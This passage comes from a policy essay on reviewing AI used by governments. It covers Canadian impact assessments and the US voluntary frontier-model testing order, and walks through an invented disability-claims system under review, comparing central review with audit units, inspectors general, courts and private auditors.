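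The evidence on compliance is discouraging. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tried. At the time, the government's website had fewer than two dozen completed impact assessments. Some of the tools may not have needed one, because the register includes research projects, internal tools and systems that predate the directive, but it would be surprising if fewer than one in ten did.

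Canada has no office that looks for automated systems that departments haven't reported. The Treasury Board's staff maintain the Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire and advise departments, but departments have to report their own systems. The result closely resembles California's first inventory, in which agencies reported no high-risk systems.

### Testing private companies' models

The newest arrangement covers AI that the government didn't build and may never use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, had voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI by spring 2026, according to an industry executive quoted by CPO Magazine. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. That alarmed officials in Washington, NPR's *Trump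 signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports, and the White House began work on a broader scheme.

A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release. President Trump backed away from it, and the order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days (Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The order directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop benchmarks for identifying "covered frontier models". Companies could then submit such a model up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", organizations given early access to strengthen their defenses (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026)).

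The order says that nothing in its section on testing authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A company can therefore decline to submit a model, or submit one and release it whatever the testers find. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that in late July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme would be voluntary in practice. The doubt about whether it would be voluntary is reasonable, because a lab that wants federal contracts may not feel free to refuse, and the government can put pressure on a company in other ways.

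An official said on August 3 that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House didn't publish it or disclose how it would measure models or when testing would begin (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, though the framework itself isn't, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026).

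There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, as there is with an AI office's test cases, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure. Outsiders could safely know who runs the tests, how long they take and how a company can object.

The secrecy also favors the companies that have seen the draft, because they can plan their releases around the rules while smaller rivals have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The "trusted partners" provision could add to the advantage if large developers steer early access towards their own customers. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

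Even the companies that take part may learn little. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the government will share results with developers only "as appropriate". The order sets no deadlines for the government's answers and no clear standard for calling a model "covered", so a developer would struggle to contest that label. By contrast, an agency that disagrees with OIRA can take the dispute to the president.

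The White House followed the framework with another executive order in September. In October the president announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. If the task force takes charge of the tests, publication of the results will probably become less likely, since intelligence officials are used to keeping their findings secret.

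### How reviewing a product differs

Unlike agency heads, a company's managers don't work for the president. An agency usually waits if OIRA misses its 90-day limit, but a company can treat the end of the June order's 30-day period as permission to release.

Reviewers of a general-purpose model also have to look for the worst thing any user might do with it, such as breaking into a power company's network. If testers don't find such an ability, it may only be because they didn't try hard enough, and thirty days gives them little time to try.

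Workload would be less of a problem for reviews of companies' models than for reviews of agencies' AI, which involve hundreds of systems, most of them much less capable. If three companies each submitted six models a year and every review took the full 30 days, the government would have one or two models under review at a time and could put a whole team on each.

The right decision on two companies' products could also be the same for different reasons, which makes precedent less useful than it is for rules. A benefits agency can switch its system off, return to human decisions and reopen the claims, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, whatever a later review finds.

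### Which of OIRA's weaknesses recur

Avoidance is a problem for almost all of these checks. Agencies label their own AI, Canadian departments score their own systems, and companies choose whether to submit a model. FedRAMP has the clearest trigger for review of the four, but agencies still used hundreds of unapproved services. Random checks of unreported and low-risk systems therefore seem more important than a better definition of high risk.

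Long delays recur only where someone has to wait for an answer, which among these four happens mainly at FedRAMP. OMB's memoranda avoid OIRA's queues by letting agencies proceed without waiting for an answer, but a missed deadline then has no automatic consequence. For a system that could wrongly deny thousands of claims, a missed deadline with no consequence seems worse than a slow review. FedRAMP's recent record suggests that an office can shorten the wait by reusing tests and automating routine ones, while still requiring approval.

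The tests of private models involve more secrecy than OIRA's reviews. OIRA works under a published order and lists the rules it is reviewing, whereas the rules for testing models are unpublished. Canada does better on paper, since departments must publish their assessments and peer reviews. The OMB inventories fall in between, with a public entry for most systems but very little about how well they work.

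The lack of checks after approval is the weakness that recurs least. FedRAMP requires monthly scans and yearly assessments, while OIRA has nothing comparable. OMB also requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI, though few have reported doing so. FedRAMP can carry out these checks because suppliers want to keep their approval and know they could lose it, whereas agencies using high-impact AI have no central approval to lose.

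## One AI system taken through review, and the alternatives to a central office

The disability system in the earlier examples is invented, as are the agency, supplier, dates and test results below. The agency receives 100,000 claims a year, about a twentieth as many as the Social Security Administration. A language model reads each medical file and recommends approval or denial, and an official signs the decision.

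Real agencies are moving in this direction. Social Security claimants were waiting 231 days for a first decision in August 2024, and a single medical file can exceed 1,000 pages, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). The backlog has since fallen to 830,000 claims (Washington Examiner, *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*, 2026). Some examiners already use IMAGEN, a tool that finds key evidence in these files. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal support for improving it. GAO's chief scientist told Congress that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) expects generative AI to help with "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims (Thomas, *VA Disability Benefits*, 2026).

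### Six months to a conditional approval

The hypothetical review uses the two bodies proposed earlier: testers who report to Congress and a decision office inside OMB. They have 90 days from the date the file is complete.

| Date | Event | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2028 | The agency submits its file | 0 |
| January 21 | Reviewers list everything that is missing | 3 |
| February 15 | The agency completes the file, and the 90 days begin | 0 |
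| March 15 | The decision office rules on the supplier's secrecy claim | 4 |
| May 15 | The deadline passes, and a limited trial begins | 10 |
| July 10 | The decision office approves the system with a condition | 8 |
| July 24 | The agency starts using the system | 0 |
| March 2029 | The supplier offers a new model | 5 |
| July 2031 | The approval comes up for renewal | 5 |

The first file includes tests on only 50 claims from people with rarer disabilities, the smaller of the two groups of claimants. The testers have 1,000 such claims of their own but need the supplier's cooperation to use them.

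The supplier claims its training data, its instructions to the model and the error rates for each group are trade secrets. The decision office withholds the first two and publishes the error rates, as the contract allows. The supplier also wants all tests to run on its own computers, where it could record the test claims. The testers can easily replace claims from the larger group, so they run 2,000 of those on the supplier's computers by April 10. Claims from the smaller group are too scarce to risk, so the testers wait to run those until June, when the supplier installs a copy of the model on a government computer.

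By then the deadline has passed, and the agency is using the system on 5 percent of claims while staff check every denial before it takes effect. In eight weeks the trial covers about 770 claims, but only about 77 come from the smaller group, too few to give a reliable error rate.

In the full tests, the system wrongly denies 20 of 2,000 claims from the larger group and 110 of 1,000 from the smaller one. Staff do worse than the system on the larger group and better on the smaller one. The decision office therefore approves the system for the larger group only, which should cut wrongful denials from 4,200 a year to 1,500.

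The review's 25 reviewer-days don't include the most laborious part, which was establishing the right answer to each of the 3,000 test claims. If each claim took two officials three hours each, the work would occupy ten people for about a year. That much work is practical only if the testers reuse the claims for other systems and later versions, but each reuse increases the damage a leak would do.

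### An update and a renewal

In March 2029 the supplier offers a new model, which counts as a material change even if its results look similar. It wrongly denies 48 of 1,000 test claims from the smaller group, far fewer than the old model, but 30 of 2,000 from the larger group, up from 20. The supplier can truthfully say the new model is more accurate overall. But if the agency used it for everyone, wrongful denials would rise from 1,500 a year to about 1,830, because staff now handle the smaller group's claims, on which the old model did badly.

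The decision office allows the new model for the smaller group, provided that an official decides from scratch every claim the model would deny. The old model stays in use for the larger group, which works only if the contract requires the supplier to keep it available.

Delaying an update can also do harm. The Veterans Affairs inspector general found that late changes to an automated system had caused the department to process some burial benefits incorrectly (*Delays in Pension Automation Updates*, 2025). The inspector general estimated that 83 percent of the death benefit claims in that review contained some kind of error, MeriTalk reported.

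At renewal in 2031, the agency's records show that officials in three regional offices accept almost every recommended denial within two minutes. The decision office renews the approval but bars those offices from using the system until their staff pass a check on sampled claims. Cursory review has also happened without AI. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) reports on the inspector general's review of the Philadelphia office, which followed a hotline complaint that a senior employee there was "blindly" approving hundreds of disability decisions a day.

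Officials who reject recommendations should have to give reasons too. FedScoop reported that a dozen overrides of the VA's rating software led to more than $67,000 in wrongful payments and medical costs.

### Where good choices conflict

The review protected the smaller group, but it also delayed a better system for everyone else. Without a review, the agency would have wrongly denied 2,000 claims a year from January. During the 28-week wait, staff kept making errors at the old rate, which added nearly 1,200 wrongful denials. The condition then prevented 500 a year, so the review needed almost two and a half years to make up for the delay. The real figure would be somewhat lower, since the agency needed some of the 28 weeks to install the system and train staff.

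Approving the system for the larger group as soon as those tests finished would have helped. If use had begun on April 24, the delay would have added about 630 wrongful denials, and the review would have made up for them in 15 months. But the agency and the supplier would have had less reason to help finish the remaining tests once the agency had the system for 90 percent of its claims. Delay also does more harm when staff make more mistakes. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that staff made errors in about 34 percent of cases about reducing veterans' payments in 2024. That figure counts errors of any kind, so the share of wrong outcomes may be much lower.

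The office must also decide what to publish and when. Suppose a tester emails a colleague that the model may treat missing medical records as a sign of good health. Such a flaw could matter a lot to claimants without insurance or a home, who often have few records, but the tester is only guessing. The office should keep the email private and test the idea. If the tests confirm it, publishing the flaw at once could encourage people to pad their files with duplicates. The office could instead publish the error rates immediately and the cause after 60 days, when the agency should have fixed the flaw. Some claimants would lose appeals in those 60 days because they did not know their best argument, so the office should tell hearing officers the cause right away.

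If the office had no duty to publish, outsiders might have to sue to see its records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued in March 2026 for records about an AI program that decides in advance whether Medicare will cover certain treatments. New records were still coming out in October, when Cohen and Guariglia (2026) described them in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

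Independence can leave a reviewer unable to enforce its recommendations. By June 2026, Social Security had implemented none of the three recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier, according to GAO (2026). If the testers alone had told the invented agency to exclude the smaller group, it might have ignored them too. OMB can enforce the condition, while the testers' independence keeps officials from editing the error rates for political reasons. But if the White House has promised shorter waits, the president can still overrule the condition. About 500 more people a year in the smaller group would then wrongly lose benefits, though the public would know why.

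A single standard would make agencies easier to compare, but the same limit does not suit every system. Veterans Affairs has software that grants benefits to the survivors of veterans and passes every claim it cannot grant to staff. A limit on wrongful denials would be almost useless for checking that software, whose typical mistake is to pay someone who doesn't qualify. Langevin argues that agencies need room to judge the risks in their own fields, but that this does not justify different procedures for managing those risks. The center could therefore set the definitions, the sample sizes and the groups to test, and let each agency propose its own limits and defend them in public. Some agencies would argue for loose limits, and the center would have to spend time resisting them.

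### What other checkers would catch

Without a central office, several other bodies could examine the invented system:

| Checker | What it would probably catch | How early | Who could demand a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's audit unit | Weak tests, bad updates and officials who approve everything | Before purchase | The head of the agency |
| Inspector general | Wrong payments, faulty letters and careless approvals | Usually a year or more after use begins | The head of the agency or Congress, using the findings |
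| GAO | Problems that several agencies share | Usually after use begins | Congress, using the findings |
| Courts | Harm to people who sue, and gaps in an audit | After a denial and often an appeal | A judge |
| Private auditor | Errors in the tests it runs | Before purchase | Whoever requires its certificate |

The audit unit has the best access. It could test claims from the smaller group before the agency signed a contract, and it could watch officials at work every day. But its managers may not want to hear about a problem. In April 2020, a VA analyst reported that the software for survivors' benefits omitted all the evidence except the death certificate from its decisions. The department closed the report that month without acting and began phasing in the automation in May.

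Six years later, VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that the problem had persisted. Nearly all of an estimated 8,100 decisions from September 2023 through August 2024 had at least one legal or procedural deficiency. Most people who received benefits were entitled to them, but at least 2 percent of the decisions led to improper payments. The department checked the automated decisions with a less demanding checklist than it used for human decisions, so the checks could not find the missing information.

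The inspector general found what the department's own checks had missed, but slowly. The first briefing for officials came about seven months after the period under review, and the public report after 20 months. At the same pace, a report on the invented system's first year would appear about 32 months after use began. By then, an unreviewed system would have wrongly denied about 1,300 more people in the smaller group than staff would have.

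An ordinary audit might also miss the problem. VA OIG examined 160 decisions and chose half of them from high blood pressure cases because early tests had pointed to errors there. A random sample of 160 claims from the invented agency would include about 16 from the smaller group, with perhaps two wrongful denials among them. And an inspector general can only recommend changes. After officials learned that some decisions lacked the detailed explanations their manual required, the department removed the requirement.

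GAO has the same limitation. Veterans Affairs has implemented 28 of the 43 recommendations GAO has made about its disability program since 2021, according to Thomas. GAO's main advantage is that it can compare agencies and audit the central office. It found that four large agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. It also asked OMB for guidance on how to evaluate and audit AI models, ExecutiveGov reported.

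Courts have more power than either kind of government auditor because they can order a remedy. Caputo would have them defer to an audited system unless someone identifies a specific flaw, so many cases would depend on the quality of the audit standard. If the standard set no minimum sample size, the invented agency could meet it with a sample of 50 claims from the smaller group, and a claimant would struggle to prove that the true error rate was 11 percent.

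If the claimant did prove it, the court could order new decisions for the smaller group alone instead of canceling every decision. If 4,000 of the group's 10,000 members were eligible and the system had denied all 6,000 ineligible members, the agency would have to reopen 7,100 denials to find the 1,100 wrong ones. That is a lot of work, but much less than reopening all of a year's denials.

Caputo mentions private auditing only in a footnote, as something the government might encourage. A private auditor could have found the 11 percent error rate before the agency bought the system, but only with disability files that the agency holds. Under FedRAMP, suppliers choose and pay their own auditors. The center could avoid this by assigning an accredited auditor at random and paying it from a common fund, though it would sometimes assign a firm that knew little about disability claims.

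### The case against central review

Steinzor proposes that the president stop routine review of individual rules. In this view, OIRA is a "one-way ratchet" that weakens protection whoever is president. The legal scholar David Driesen examined the 25 rules that GAO found OIRA had significantly affected in 2001 and 2002. According to Steinzor, Driesen concluded that OIRA's changes reduced protection in 24 of them and were neutral in the other.

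Steinzor's main example is coal ash, the waste from power plants. After a huge spill in Tennessee, EPA proposed strict rules for disposing of the ash. Electric companies argued that the rules would frighten people away from recycled ash, which builders use in concrete and wallboard, though EPA's experience suggested otherwise. During OIRA's review, the cost-benefit analysis grew from about 165 pages to 242, and its worst case came to include $233.5 billion in losses from this "stigma," assuming that recycling would fall by about half. Meanwhile, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company responsible for the spill, commented confidentially on the draft as a fellow government body.

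Steinzor considers missed opportunities an even greater harm. While OIRA examined rules one at a time, nobody at the White House dealt properly with problems that crossed agencies, such as unsafe imports. Twelve agencies shared responsibility for food safety, and each year the FDA inspected only about 8 percent of the foreign drug plants it knew of. Steinzor would leave individual rules to agency heads, whom the Senate confirms and Congress can question, and have White House staff work on shared problems and agencies' funding. Agencies' own economists already write the cost-benefit analyses, so that work would continue.

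The argument is strong for rules. OIRA's defenders can point to cases where it supported stronger protection, but Steinzor disputes the examples given by John Graham, its former administrator. Bressman and Vandenbergh's interviews with former EPA officials support the same conclusion as Driesen's study. The Center for Progressive Reform, which Steinzor once led, now calls for an "overhaul" of OIRA.

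The claim that central review weakens protection is less convincing for AI. An EPA limit on coal ash restrains someone else's dangerous activity, so a reviewer who weakens it exposes the public to more risk. But when a benefits agency deploys a faulty model, the agency itself is the source of the danger, and review helps protect the public from it. An exception is the model Veterans Affairs uses to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that doctors can contact them, where a long review of an improvement could lead to deaths.

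Agencies have also tried governing their own AI, with uneven results. FedScoop found that some met OMB's April 2026 deadline for safeguards, while others missed it or still had gaps. It also reported that the Small Business Administration did not comply with the law on AI inventories until spring 2026, although it had used machine learning since at least 2021. This is evidence against relying on agency heads alone, but it does not prove that a central office would do better, because nobody has tried one. An office inside OMB could become increasingly willing to approve systems if the White House wanted more AI. The office could make this drift visible by publishing how often it loosened or tightened its testers' recommended conditions.

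Steinzor's point about missed opportunities applies just as much to AI. An office that spent all its time reviewing files could easily neglect the shortage of testers or a fault in a model that ten agencies use.

### A smaller center

A mixed arrangement would answer much of this criticism. The center would write the test methods, keep the banks of test claims, accredit private auditors and share what agencies learn. Agencies' audit units would use those methods to review most high-impact systems. The center would itself review only the most serious uses, those that can deprive someone of income, liberty or medical care and that either affect thousands of people or do harm that is hard to reverse.

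Suppose 60 of the 445 high-impact uses met this test and each review took 25 reviewer-days, as in the invented case. If the center also spent five days rechecking each of 40 other systems a year, it would need about ten reviewers, including some spare capacity. Reviewing all 445 in a year would take about 63 reviewers. The center would need fewer reviewers partly because agencies would take on more of the work, and some agencies are not ready for that. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington was still developing its waiver policy when Langevin reviewed its compliance plan. The center could assign accredited auditors to agencies like that.

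The main drawback is weaker protection outside the most serious uses. With 40 random checks a year among 385 systems, a bad system would have less than a one-in-three chance of being checked within three years. The center should therefore be able to call in a system early if it draws complaints or shows unusual error rates. Inspectors general would check whether the audit units did their job, GAO would audit the center, and courts would defer to an audit only if it had followed the center's methods.

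The hypothetical system would still need central review because it recommends denials. The agency could avoid that review by letting the model approve only the clearest claims and leaving the rest to staff, as Veterans Affairs does with survivors' benefits. Unlike most ways of avoiding review, this would make the system less dangerous, although the agency's own auditors would still have to check for improper payments.
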